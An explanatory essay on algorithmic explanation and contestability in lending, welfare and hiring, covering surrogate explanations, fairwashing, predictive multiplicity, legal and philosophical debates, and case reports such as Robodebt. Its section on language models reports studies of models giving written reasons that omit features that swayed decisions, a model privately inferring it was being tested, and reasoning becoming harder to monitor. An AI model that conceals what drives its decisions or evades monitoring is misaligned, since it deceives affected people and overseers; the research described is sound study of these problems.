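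On the scorecard above, LIME would recover the right weights, because the scorecard is itself a straight-line formula. But suppose the lender's real model stops counting income above 35,000. A formula fitted to incomes near 30,000 would still show half a point per thousand, and the applicant would conclude that 8,000 more would be enough. That increase would bring her score only to 17.5 − 10 + 6 = 13.5. Fitting over a wider range of incomes would reveal the cap but describe cases like hers less exactly.

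A developer can also create this mismatch deliberately. Hinns and colleagues describe *fairwashing*, in which someone presents a model as fairer than it is. One way is to fit a simple model, called a surrogate, that mostly agrees with the real one but relies less on sensitive features. Another way exploits the altered records that LIME and SHAP use, many of which don't resemble any real applicant. A developer can build a model that discriminates on realistic records but not on unrealistic ones, and these methods will then produce an explanation that doesn't reveal the discrimination.

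Popoola and Sheppard conclude that after-the-fact methods are structurally incapable of certifying that a model reasons about different groups in the same way. These methods can still help find faults. For example, if changing only the recorded sex on a realistic application reverses the decision, that one test shows that sex mattered.

### Models that people can read from the start

If a simple surrogate gives the same answers as the real model for everyone, the lender could have used it in the first place. Otherwise, it is the wrong explanation for the people whose answers differ. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a similar argument in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). She recommended that developers use models that people can read for high-stakes decisions, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard with few terms. The model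 is then its own explanation. Staff can redo the calculation by hand, and they have a chance of spotting a mistyped figure or a relevant fact that the model ignores.

The usual objection to readable models is that they predict less accurately. Rudin argued that this is not necessarily so, especially when the data has meaningful columns, such as income and payment history. Popoola and Sheppard take the other side, describing the tensions between accuracy, fairness and explainability as more a structural problem than an engineering one.

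Both positions are partly right, because restricting the form of a model can never improve the best fit available, but it may not worsen it either. In an example from Hinns and colleagues, the right answer is "yes" for women earning up to 50,000 and men earning more, and "no" for everyone else. A standard straight-line model gets about half of such cases right, no better than tossing a coin. Yet the correct rule fits in one sentence, so the failure of one readable form does not mean that every readable form would fail. Readable models are harder to build for photographs and free text, which have no meaningful columns.

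A lender can settle the matter for its own data by training both kinds of model and comparing them on past applications that were not used to train either one. Retail banks have long used linear scorecards, according to Hinns and colleagues, partly because they are robust and easy to govern. In consumer credit, at least, the burden of proof seems to fall on whoever wants to replace a scorecard with an opaque model.

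A readable model may still be unfair. Wachter and colleagues cite an experiment in which relying mainly on features that people considered fair made an algorithm slightly more racially biased and less accurate. A readable model also doesn't help an applicant if the lender keeps it secret.

### What someone needs to overturn a decision

*Contestation* means challenging an output as wrong or unjustified, while recourse means accepting the output and adapting to it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that standard explanations give weak grounds for contestation, even when the person's intuitions about what is reasonable are correct.

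In their argument, a decision is wrong if the lender, applying its own cut-off, would have decided differently had it known the true chance of repayment for people with that record. Suppose, adapting one of their proofs, that the lender approves anyone with a predicted chance above 50%. An applicant's true chance is 20%, the model predicts 40%, and the lender refuses her. A counterfactual shows her that someone almost identical would have been approved. She is right that two such similar people should get the same answer, but the other person's true chance is 26%, which the model overestimates at 52%. So the lender's mistake would be approving that person, not refusing her.

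Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for two other kinds of explanation. If a LIME weight points in an absurd direction, such as counting a request for a bigger loan in the applicant's favor, it can show only that the model's estimates are wrong somewhere near the applicant. "Anchors", which are rules stating which features were enough to fix the decision, have the same limit. An anchor that conflicts with common sense shows an error near the applicant but not necessarily in her case. Most models make errors somewhere, so a lender could accept this evidence without changing anything.

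They propose that each person should instead receive the feature values the deployer used, a measure of how much equally good models disagree about that person, limited access to query the model, and a way to add information.

The feature values are the simplest to challenge. If the lender recorded a missed payment that never happened, the applicant can prove the error. With query access to the model, she can then enter the corrected record and see the score rise from 11 to 21. Her argument is strong because the lender can reject it only by doubting its own model.

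The limit on queries matters because, if each query returned a score, four would be enough to work out this lender's whole formula: one for her own record and one for a small change to each feature. Competitors and applicants tempted to game the system would want that formula. Four queries would reveal far less about a large learned model.

*Predictive multiplicity* means that several equally accurate models disagree about the same individual. Training involves many choices that the data do not settle, including arbitrary ones such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose another scorecard takes off only 6 points per missed payment and predicts repayments just as well overall. It would give the applicant 15 − 6 + 6 = 15, and she would get the loan.

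Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a measure. The lender trains many models by the same procedure, with different arbitrary choices, and counts how many would accept her:

θ = the smaller of (share of models that accept, share of models that refuse)

If 30 out of 100 models accept her, θ is 0.3. If the correct decision is to accept her, 70 of the models are wrong about her, and if it is to refuse her, 30 are. Either way, a model drawn at random from the procedure has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, assuming her record is accurate.

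She would have good reason to ask for a closer look, although the figure does not show that she should get the loan. A θ of zero does not prove that a refusal was right either, because all 100 models learned from the same data and may share a mistake. Multiplicity also lends some support to Rudin's position, because a developer with many equally accurate models to choose from has a better chance of finding a readable one.

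Adding information is for records that are accurate but incomplete, such as one that shows an applicant's missed payments but not that she was in hospital at the time. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor with more information makes, on average, no more mistakes than one with less. But a lender has no model of what a hospital letter implies for repayment, so the applicant has to persuade a person, and the outcome may depend on how well she argues.

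All this would cost deployers money, and some would object to revealing trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that a right to contest means little without such evidence, and that European data protection law arguably already provides for it. They acknowledge that their approach is narrower than the word "contestation" might suggest, because it holds deployers to their own standards without challenging those standards. It would not help a borrower who is refused because the lender's cut-off does not account for how a refusal would harm her.

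### Reasons given by language models

Unlike a scorecard, a language model can write out reasons before it gives its decision. This text, called its *chain of thought*, reads like an account of how the model reached the answer, and a deployer could copy it straight into a refusal letter.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such accounts leave out. The researchers had seven language models decide on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. Another language model looked at a few applications and suggested features that might sway a decision. For each feature, the researchers made paired versions of applications, one with the feature strengthened and one with it removed, and recorded when the decision changed.

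Any one change might be due to chance, but chance should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. A clear imbalance over many pairs therefore shows that the feature had an influence. Arcuschin and colleagues counted the influence as unstated if the written reasons cited the feature in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

In one pair, the loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, reasoning that the applicant's debts were an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, reasoning that other strengths outweighed the same debts. Its reasoning did not mention religion in either case. Across all 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the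 responses where the decision changed.

The other unstated effects were of similar size. Those involving gender favoured women, and those involving race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Some involved none of these characteristics. For example, the model Gemma 3 27B approved loan applications written in a formal tone 4.4 points more often than informal ones. An earlier study of hiring by Karvonen and Marks (2025), which Arcuschin and colleagues cite, found larger effects of 6 to 12 points for gender and race. The difference is consistent with that study's finding that written reasoning makes the effects smaller, although it evidently does not remove them.

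The individual results call for some caution. About a third of the effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. Changing a name can also change other things a reader might infer, such as social class, and an unstated factor may be legitimate. Still, the method is fairly good at detecting hidden preferences. When the researchers planted some in a model, the method detected 85% of them and never flagged an openly stated preference as hidden.

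A model can also mention a feature but misstate how it affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' likely ethnicity, sometimes to say it was irrelevant to the loan. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a dismissal as a mention, so their list would omit a model that called a feature irrelevant but was influenced by it anyway.

The affected person sees only her own application and the reasons given for the decision, which may be sensible, relevant and true of her file. She could not tell from them that another sentence in her application would have changed the result. Asking the model what she should have done differently may not help. Arcuschin and colleagues, citing a 2025 study by Mayne and colleagues, note that language models are unreliable at identifying the smallest change to an input that would have changed their decision. The deployer can do better by editing her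 application and running it through the model again, preferably many times.

Researchers have also tried to examine the activity inside the model instead of its written reasons. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a team at the AI company Anthropic trained one language model to describe in text another's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. A second model then had to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the text must carry.

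The descriptions revealed user traits that the model could infer from context, such as gender or occupation, and cases in which a Claude model had inferred that it was being tested but did not write this. In a hiring system, such a description could show that the model had inferred an applicant's gender from a CV that never mentioned it. It would not show that gender affected the decision, and the researcher would still have to change the CV to find out. The training also does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies by other methods.

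The need for tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly may be growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such tools. The team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) had already described a similar change at Google DeepMind.

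Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, the small units of a network, even in models with trillions of weights. If so, the prospects for explaining whole models are better than many researchers had feared. To explain why a model refused one applicant, someone would still have to trace how those neurons worked together to process that applicant's file.

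## Arguments about what is owed to the person affected

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether a lender would have a duty to tell an applicant how a network processed her file, even if researchers could trace this. Some think she has a stronger claim to a good reason, a well-tested system or a decision made some other way.

### Acting on one's own behalf

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) begins with Josef K., whom the police in Kafka's *The Trial* arrest without telling him the charge. He cannot defend himself, and he could not have avoided arrest, because nobody tells him the rules. Teachers in Washington, D.C. faced something similar after the city introduced a complex, proprietary model of teacher performance in 2009. The city used the model's scores in deciding whom to fire, and the teachers could find no one to explain the scores.

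K. and the teachers lacked what Vredenburgh calls *informed self-advocacy*. People who have it can make their interests known when an institution sets its rules, plan ahead to meet those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness.

Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this account, a right limits what decision-makers may do, and a proposed right must meet three conditions:

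- It protects an important, widespread interest that is under threat.
- It protects that interest better than the alternatives would.
- Its cost is tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject it.

On the first condition, Vredenburgh argues that self-advocacy matters most in institutions that people cannot avoid and that give some people authority over others. These include private institutions that control things people need, such as credit. She argues that the use of such power is neither fair nor legitimate if the people subject to it cannot learn the rules or correct mistakes.

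Giving people evidence of unfairness and letting them draw their own conclusions may not be enough, because many would not know how to interpret it. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for several low-skilled jobs that required a personality test, but got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have that kind of help. Someone who learns that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, let alone that it is a doubtful one.

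The third condition is the hardest to meet. A simple explanation may leave out what the person needs, while a detailed, personal one is expensive to produce and hard to follow. Vredenburgh proposes that deployers state their general rules, the main reasons for them, and what usually helps people meet them. People would also get free expert help in using this information, much as benefit claimants once did from caseworkers. Deployers would not have to reconstruct how their systems handled an individual file.

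She argues that knowing a system's general rules is often enough to expose a mistake. An Australian system for detecting welfare debts treated annual income as if it were earned evenly through the year. Seasonal workers who had rightly claimed benefits in their months without work therefore appeared to owe money. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own case.

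That example suits her argument because the method was simple and its flaw was easy to see. For complex models, she relies partly on simplified versions and accepts that some of the resulting explanations will be somewhat inaccurate. But when the stakes are high and an institution distributes harms or entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply.

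Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to explanation. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and can be independently checked. But in some decisions, nobody can state the criteria in advance. A theatre director, for example, may discover what a part needs only by watching the auditions. If she had to use criteria that outsiders could verify, she might choose based on the actors' years of experience and cast a worse actor. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that requiring full explanations would make such decisions worse, and that when deployers do owe full explanations, they owe them for reasons of legality, fairness or trust.

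This objection has little force against a benefits agency, because legislators have already written down who qualifies. It has some force against a lender, which knows that it wants repayment but still has to discover what predicts it. Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation* (2025), also accept that explanations can matter, but consider a general right to them often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

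### Notice and a hearing

An older legal argument applies when a government uses the algorithm. The US Constitution forbids the government to take away a person's liberty or property without due process of law, and courts treat some welfare benefits as property. An agency must therefore tell people what it intends to do and why, and give them a chance to respond. Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation undermines both protections.

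She gives the example of a sixty-year-old woman in Colorado who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the streets. Federal law counts her as homeless, which could increase her food stamps, but the state's software does not classify her as homeless. Perhaps the caseworker misunderstood the stay with her sister, or a programmer wrongly excluded everyone who stays with relatives. Or the result may depend on the software's question about whether she is a "beggar", which no state or federal policy requires anyone to ask.

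The woman cannot tell which of these happened, so she does not know whether to dispute the facts or the rule. US law provides hearings for the facts of individual cases and public consultation for new rules. A programmer who alters a rule while coding it creates policy without either procedure. According to Citron, the programmers of the Colorado system changed more than 900 rules.

A hearing may not help the woman much if the hearing officer assumes that computers rarely make mistakes. An expert witness could explain the code, but courts weigh the cost of any extra procedure against its likely benefit, a test that comes from the Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Suppose, with invented figures, that the expert costs $40,000, the woman stands to lose $3,000, and there is a 50% chance that the testimony will reveal a flaw and restore her benefits. In her case alone, the expected benefit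 is

0.5 × $3,000 = $1,500

and a court would refuse. But if the same flaw affects 1,000 people and programmers can fix it once for all of them, the expected benefit is $1.5 million for the same $40,000. Citron argues that courts should do the second calculation. She contrasts this with full hearings for suspended school pupils, which the Supreme Court declined to require. A school would have to pay for every such hearing separately, whereas a software correction costs almost nothing to repeat.

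Citron also proposes that agencies' software keep an *audit trail*, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. Hearing officers would receive training about their tendency to trust computers and would have to explain in detail any reliance on a computer's result.

Her calculation works best for rules that people have written, because a learned model may have no faulty line to correct. Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that developers have few ways to change such a model's behaviour other than retraining it, and that the effects of more targeted changes are hard to predict. Correcting the woman's result might then alter other people's, so the benefit would be harder to estimate and the correction would no longer be almost free.

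The constitutional argument also applies only to the state. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) argue that the due process tradition should inform safeguards for scoring systems, including a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on a mistaken score. Applying this to a private lender requires a further premise, such as Vredenburgh's point that people cannot realistically avoid some private institutions.

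### Reasons that could justify the decision

A person can know exactly how a lender calculated her score and still not know why the lender thinks it was right to refuse her. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that lenders owe consumers a justification, and that explaining the computation does not provide one.

She might learn from an attribution that a missed payment took five points off her score. A justification might instead read: "Our policy is to refuse anyone who has missed a payment in the past year, because such customers default twice as often. The law allows us to consider this. Your file shows a missed payment in March, and you have not told us of any special circumstances." She could then dispute the default figures, the law, the entry for March, or whether anyone had asked about her circumstances.

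Górski argues that technical explanations mainly help developers find faults and improve models. Consumers need information they can act on, and a list of weights rarely gives them that. He also borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion (the *context of discovery*) and the reasons that support it (the *context of justification*). People expect a judge to give the facts, the law and an argument connecting them, not to report which neurons fired during the trial. A court that relies on an expert also cannot simply announce that the expert has decided. Górski thinks the same should hold for a bank that relies on an outside credit score, and he concludes that the right to explanation in European consumer credit law should include a justification.

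A deployer could, however, write an excellent justification for a decision it made on other grounds. Arcuschin and colleagues found language models justifying loan decisions in this way. The same danger applies to Górski's own suggestion that language models could draft justifications, with logical rules as a check.

Courts deal with a similar problem partly through appeals, where another judge examines the stated reasons. Appeals can catch bad reasons, but they are much less effective at catching good reasons that played no part in the decision. To catch those in an algorithmic decision, someone has to test the model itself. Górski is right that a consumer needs more than weights, but the consumer also needs someone to have done that testing.

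### Whether people meet the same standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues suspect that critics demand more of algorithms than of people. Human decisions often depend on hunches and first impressions. The paper quotes a researcher's remark that a well-groomed young applicant has a better chance than a dishevelled one with a human credit checker. People also misjudge their own motives and invent reasons for their decisions afterwards.

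The reasons people give for their decisions are usually good enough. Someone who buys a house after months of thought will probably explain the choice by naming one or two decisive factors. Zerilli and colleagues argue that official decisions have the same basic form, so algorithmic decisions should be explained in the same way. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which explains behaviour by beliefs and desires rather than by internal machinery. They support a right to explanation and object only to making it a right to see a system's "innards".

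Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that the argument overlooks a difference between human and AI opacity. The hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly stable and similar from one person to the next, so others know roughly what mistakes to expect. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different purposes, so the systems may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. Hill's most extreme case, taken from writers who consider AI a threat to human survival, is a system that carries out its instructions in a strange and catastrophic way. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some kinds of situation.

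Hill gives a good reason to examine algorithms more closely, though not necessarily by asking for explanations. Software is in one respect easier to examine than a person, because a tester can submit the same application a thousand times with one word changed, while a loan officer would soon notice. But a single model may decide for every branch of a bank, or for several banks, so its quirks can affect many more customers than one loan officer's would. Vredenburgh makes the related point that personal explanations matter less where lenders use a variety of scoring models.

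### Putting accuracy first

The philosopher Alex John London (2019) made the best-known case for accuracy over explanation in medicine. As Buijsman presents it, London observed that doctors have often used effective treatments without understanding why they work, and that they have a duty to prevent harm. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will undergo unnecessary tests. London therefore thought it a mistake to prioritise explainability where doctors do not know the underlying causes.

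Others have refined this position. According to Buijsman, Durán and Jongsma require both good test results and a reason for experts to think that a system's output is relevant to the decision. A program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail the second requirement even if it tested well. Krishnan argues that auditors can detect discrimination from the distribution of outcomes, without knowing how the model works.

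Buijsman's main reply is that patients are affected by the doctor's final decision, which may be bad even when the system is accurate. In several experiments, people ignored good advice or followed bad advice. Institutions also use explanations to find and correct errors over time, so an opaque system that scores better at launch may give worse results later. Buijsman concedes that this reply fails if an opaque system still produces better results overall.

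He therefore adds a second kind of reason, which does not depend on results. On some accounts of fair procedure, people should have a chance to speak for themselves even when it is not needed to reach the right answer. He advises against systems that in effect make the decision and leave a person to check it. A hospital could instead use software to find similar past cases, for example, so that the doctor could explain the diagnosis without referring to an opaque recommendation.

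London's argument is strongest when the doctor and patient want the same thing and a later test shows whether the system was right, as with many tumours. In lending, by contrast, greater accuracy would not help an applicant who is refused because the lender correctly predicts a 12% risk of default. Even in medicine, a patient cannot choose between a longer life and a less painful one from a recommendation alone, because the choice depends on what she values.

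### Gaming and trade secrets

Deployers often say they would explain more if it were safe. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* lists the usual worries about full transparency: people may game the system, companies may lose their competitive edge, and publishing the datasets may invade privacy.

People who know how a rule works may game it. For example, universities may build recreational facilities because a ranking counts them, without making students any better off. Vredenburgh suggests telling people what causes the outcome that matters, so that the easiest way to meet the rule is to actually improve.

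But many models reward things that do not cause the outcome they predict. An applicant who learns that the lender counts years at the same address can put off moving house, which earns her points without making her more able to repay. If the lender describes only what helps people repay, it leaves out part of its rule. The danger of gaming is thus partly a fault in the proxy, and a lender that fears disclosure might do better to choose another one. A tax office that published exactly which returns it inspects, though, would help people evade tax however good its criteria were.

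Katyal describes how trade secrets bring intellectual property into conflict with civil rights. Courts have denied defendants access to the source code of software that produced the evidence used to convict them. Górski considers secrecy less of an obstacle than it appears, because an ordinary borrower could not use source code or model weights anyway.

That is true of most borrowers, but an expert witness for the borrower may need the code to show that the lender's justification is false. The lender could share the code in confidence with the expert, a court or a regulator. A company's interest in keeping its model from competitors is a reason to limit who sees it, but does not justify withholding it from everyone outside the company.

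### Faults that individual complaints miss

Some faults would remain even if every applicant received a true explanation. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from one group and 40% of equally qualified applicants from another. The reasons in each refusal letter may be correct, but an applicant who sees only her own letter cannot detect the disparity, because that requires everyone's results.

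Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale made this kind of objection in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). An individual right helps only people who notice a problem, ask for an explanation, understand it and have the time to act on it. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the right appears to give people control that most of them cannot exercise. Even many successful complaints may correct only individual files and leave the model unchanged. They favored measures such as impact assessments and certification instead.

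Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that the public must be able to know how those who govern them use their power, and to challenge that use if necessary. Opaque systems may make this impossible. If so, deployers with power to govern have a duty to the public as well as to each affected person, and explaining each decision privately would not fulfil their duty to the public.

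An *audit* is an examination of a system by someone other than the team that runs it. Citron and Pasquale want regulators to be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy. Citron had earlier proposed that government agencies run invented cases through their software before launch, during its introduction and whenever the policy changes. Independent policy experts would write the cases and decide the right results in advance. She also suggested it might be worth keeping test details confidential so that a vendor could not program the software to pass.

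An auditor needs a standard as well as data. Vredenburgh describes a rule of thumb by which US employment regulators treat a group's hiring rate as suspicious if it is 80% or less of the most successful group's rate. At the rates above, the ratio would be 40 ÷ 60, or about 67%, so the regulators would ask the employer to justify its procedure. The ratio does not prove discrimination, but it gives them a reason to investigate that no single rejected applicant could have supplied.

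In an *impact assessment*, an organisation examines the likely effects of a system on people, ideally before using it. Katyal proposes that companies produce these assessments themselves, alongside codes of conduct. She turned to private industry because US legislators seemed reluctant to act and because companies know much more than outsiders. The obvious weakness is that a company would be assessing its own product, so Katyal also wants to protect whistleblowers such as Christopher Wylie, who risked liability for breaking a non-disclosure agreement when he revealed how Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook profiles.

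*Liability* makes developers and deployers pay for harm they cause, which gives them a reason to prevent it even without inspections. But a claimant usually has to prove that the system caused her loss, which is hard when she cannot see how it works. Lawmakers could instead require the deployer to prove that the system did not cause the loss. Even then, liability for mistakes would not help someone whom a lender turned down because of a correct prediction.

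Collective measures such as audits are also incomplete, because they may improve the system for next year's applicants and do nothing for the woman who needed a car this year. Complaints are one way auditors learn where to look. Vredenburgh's free experts could connect individual complaints to audits, because an adviser who hears from many rejected applicants can notice a pattern that none of them could see alone.

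### Refusing some uses altogether

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan go further in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They oppose the common practice in which institutions use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. For example, a court may use a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend.

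Developers defend such systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues argue that they fail by these same standards, because of faults that recur from one application to the next and that redesign does not easily remove. Four of the faults are especially relevant here:

- A prediction does not show which decision would help. A court may know that a defendant will probably miss a hearing without knowing whether to detain him or send him a reminder.
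- The data often record only a proxy, such as arrests instead of crimes.
- Much of a person's future depends on events that have not happened yet, so no data can record them.
- The person has little chance to contest the decision.

They conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful, instead of leaving critics to show that it is.

People make predictions too, which creates a difficulty for this argument. A judge who decides on bail without software still has to guess what the defendant will do, and may guess worse than the software would. Refusing the software helps only if its replacement avoids the same faults. An agency with too few places on a training course could admit everyone who meets a published condition, or draw lots, and neither requires a forecast. A lender has fewer alternatives, because if it ignored the chance of repayment, it would lend to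 people whom the debt would ruin. The case for refusal is therefore stronger for some public services than for loans.

Detention is open to a further objection, even when the predictions behind it are accurate. Vredenburgh notes that punishment is widely accepted as legitimate only if people had the opportunity to avoid it by following the rules. If a court detains someone because people with similar records tend to reoffend, that person may have had no such opportunity. A defender could reply that detention before trial is meant to protect the public, not to punish, but the detainee loses their liberty either way.

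### Disagreements about values and disagreements about facts

Suppose everyone agreed that an opaque system makes 50 wrong refusals per 1,000 cases, and that a procedure with explanations and hearings makes 60. Someone who cares only about correct results would choose the opaque system. Someone who thinks people have a claim to a hearing regardless of its effect might accept the ten extra errors, but would have to say whether 100 would be too many, a question more data would not settle.

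Citron and Vredenburgh also differ on how to weigh benefits and harms across people. Citron sums the benefits to everyone affected by a flaw, while Vredenburgh asks whether each person could reasonably reject the arrangement. Suppose an opaque system saved a million customers a dollar each but caused one family to lose its home through a mistake the family could not challenge. The total benefit might outweigh the harm, but the family would still have a reasonable objection. Whether a court may detain someone because of an accurate forecast is likewise a question of values.

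Evidence could settle much of the rest, though probably one field at a time. Researchers can measure whether an opaque model predicts better than a readable one, whether staff decide better when they use it, and whether people who receive explanations correct more mistakes. They can test whether applicants who know the rules become better borrowers or just get better scores, and whether audits find faults that complaints miss. They can also test Hill's claim that human errors are more uniform than machine errors, which he supports with a plausible argument but no measurements.

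The double-standard debate involves both facts and values. How well people know their own reasons is a factual question, but someone might accept that judges are as opaque as software and still want a person to take responsibility for a prison sentence. Zerilli and colleagues, Górski and Vredenburgh all think that affected people need reasons or rules more than an account of a system's inner workings. There is still dispute over how much a deployer must do to show that the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the output.

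## Case reports: benefits, debts and medical care

Outsiders can seldom compare the reasons a deployer gives with how its system works. In the cases below they could, at least partly, because courts, official inquiries or journalists obtained internal records or questioned the people in charge.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays attendants who help disabled and frail elderly people in Arkansas to live at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person received, according to Associated Press (2018). The Arkansas Department of Human Services explains in *Court Ordered Information* that the federal government approved a reorganised programme on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with "an objective tool". The department used an algorithm to allocate them from January 2016.

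An assessor still asked each person about their needs. The software then used the answers and the person's diagnosis to assign the person to a "resource utilization group", which determined their hours of care. Most people were limited to fewer than 40 hours a week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018), Colin Lecher's investigation for The Verge, describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs an attendant to get out of bed and use the toilet. The algorithm cut her help from 56 hours a week to 32. She learned the new figure but not how the software had calculated it. Her cut was 43%, the same as the average cut that a group of recipients alleged in court, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v.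 Ledgerwood*.

Legal Aid of Arkansas brought that case in January 2017 for seven recipients. Lecher reports that the litigation revealed two faults. The software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that left out problems caused by diabetes. Cerebral palsy was also wrongly coded, which gave hundreds of people incorrect results, mostly too few hours. Bradley Ledgerwood, after whom the case is named, has cerebral palsy, as Marshall notes in *Order*, a ruling in a federal case about the cuts. Someone with the condition could have checked every answer on their assessment without finding the fault.

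In the state case, Judge Wendell Griffen found in May 2018 that the department had not properly told the public what it was changing, and he barred it from using the algorithm for anyone until it adopted the rule correctly. His earlier order, from February 2017, had protected only the seven people who sued, so nearly all of the about 8,000 people in the programme remained subject to the algorithm for those 15 months.

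Within days, the department proposed an emergency rule that would let it keep using the formula. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt of court, according to a second Associated Press report (2018). In April 2019 the state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two because it considered that the emergency rule complied with Griffen's order, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. A government can correct a failure to give notice by giving it, even if it keeps the same formula. Arkansas did switch to a different method in 2019, but this could not restore the help people had already gone without.

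### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model trained on past applications to give each new one a risk score, and officials examined the applications with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model gave officials no reason for a high score. Parents often learned only that payments had stopped and that the authority wanted more documents.

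The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority did not need an applicant's nationality to assess the risk, because entitlement depended on lawful residence.

The score only selected people for checking. The way the authority then applied the law ruined many of them. Suppose a family's childcare costs €15,000 a year, the benefit covers €12,000, and the parents can prove that they paid €2,500 of their €3,000 share (the figures are invented). Because they could not prove the remaining €500, the authority would treat them as entitled to nothing and demand back the whole €12,000. Parents lost their savings and sometimes their homes. When some of them asked for their files, they received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

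The affair came to light slowly. The lawyer Eva González Pérez pursued the cases of parents who had used one childminding agency, and the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of them in 2017. Journalists at *Trouw* and *RTL Nieuws* and two members of parliament uncovered more. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing demands for years, until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

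The privacy regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and it has recognised tens of thousands. It is unclear how many of them the model had selected. In the best-known group of cases, a team of investigators had singled out everyone who used a particular agency, and they did not need a risk score to do so. Removing the model would therefore have spared some families, but far fewer than a proportionate repayment rule would have.

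### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt, the Australian scheme that Vredenburgh discussed, involved no machine learning. The welfare department took a person's annual income from the tax office, averaged it over 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had declared for each fortnight, as LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* describes. If the average was higher, the department calculated a debt.

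For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits. Her annual income would be 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000, so averaging would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Under a simplified rule with invented figures, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200.

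| Each fortnight on benefits | True income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due | 600 | 600 − 0.5 × 800 = 200 |
| Benefit paid | 600 | 600 |
| Apparent overpayment | 0 | 400 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$5,200, although she declared her income correctly every time.

Averaging can produce a false debt even for someone who stays registered with the department all year. In the fortnights she works, her true entitlement is zero, since A$2,000 is far above the income at which the benefit runs out. Over the year she is due 13 × 600 = A$7,800. Averaging her income makes this appear to be 26 × 200 = A$5,200, which creates a false debt of A$2,600. The total is correct if her income was steady, or if it always stayed in the range where each extra dollar reduces the benefit by the same amount. But The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging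 lacked basic common sense* points out that many Australians have casual jobs with hours that vary from week to week.

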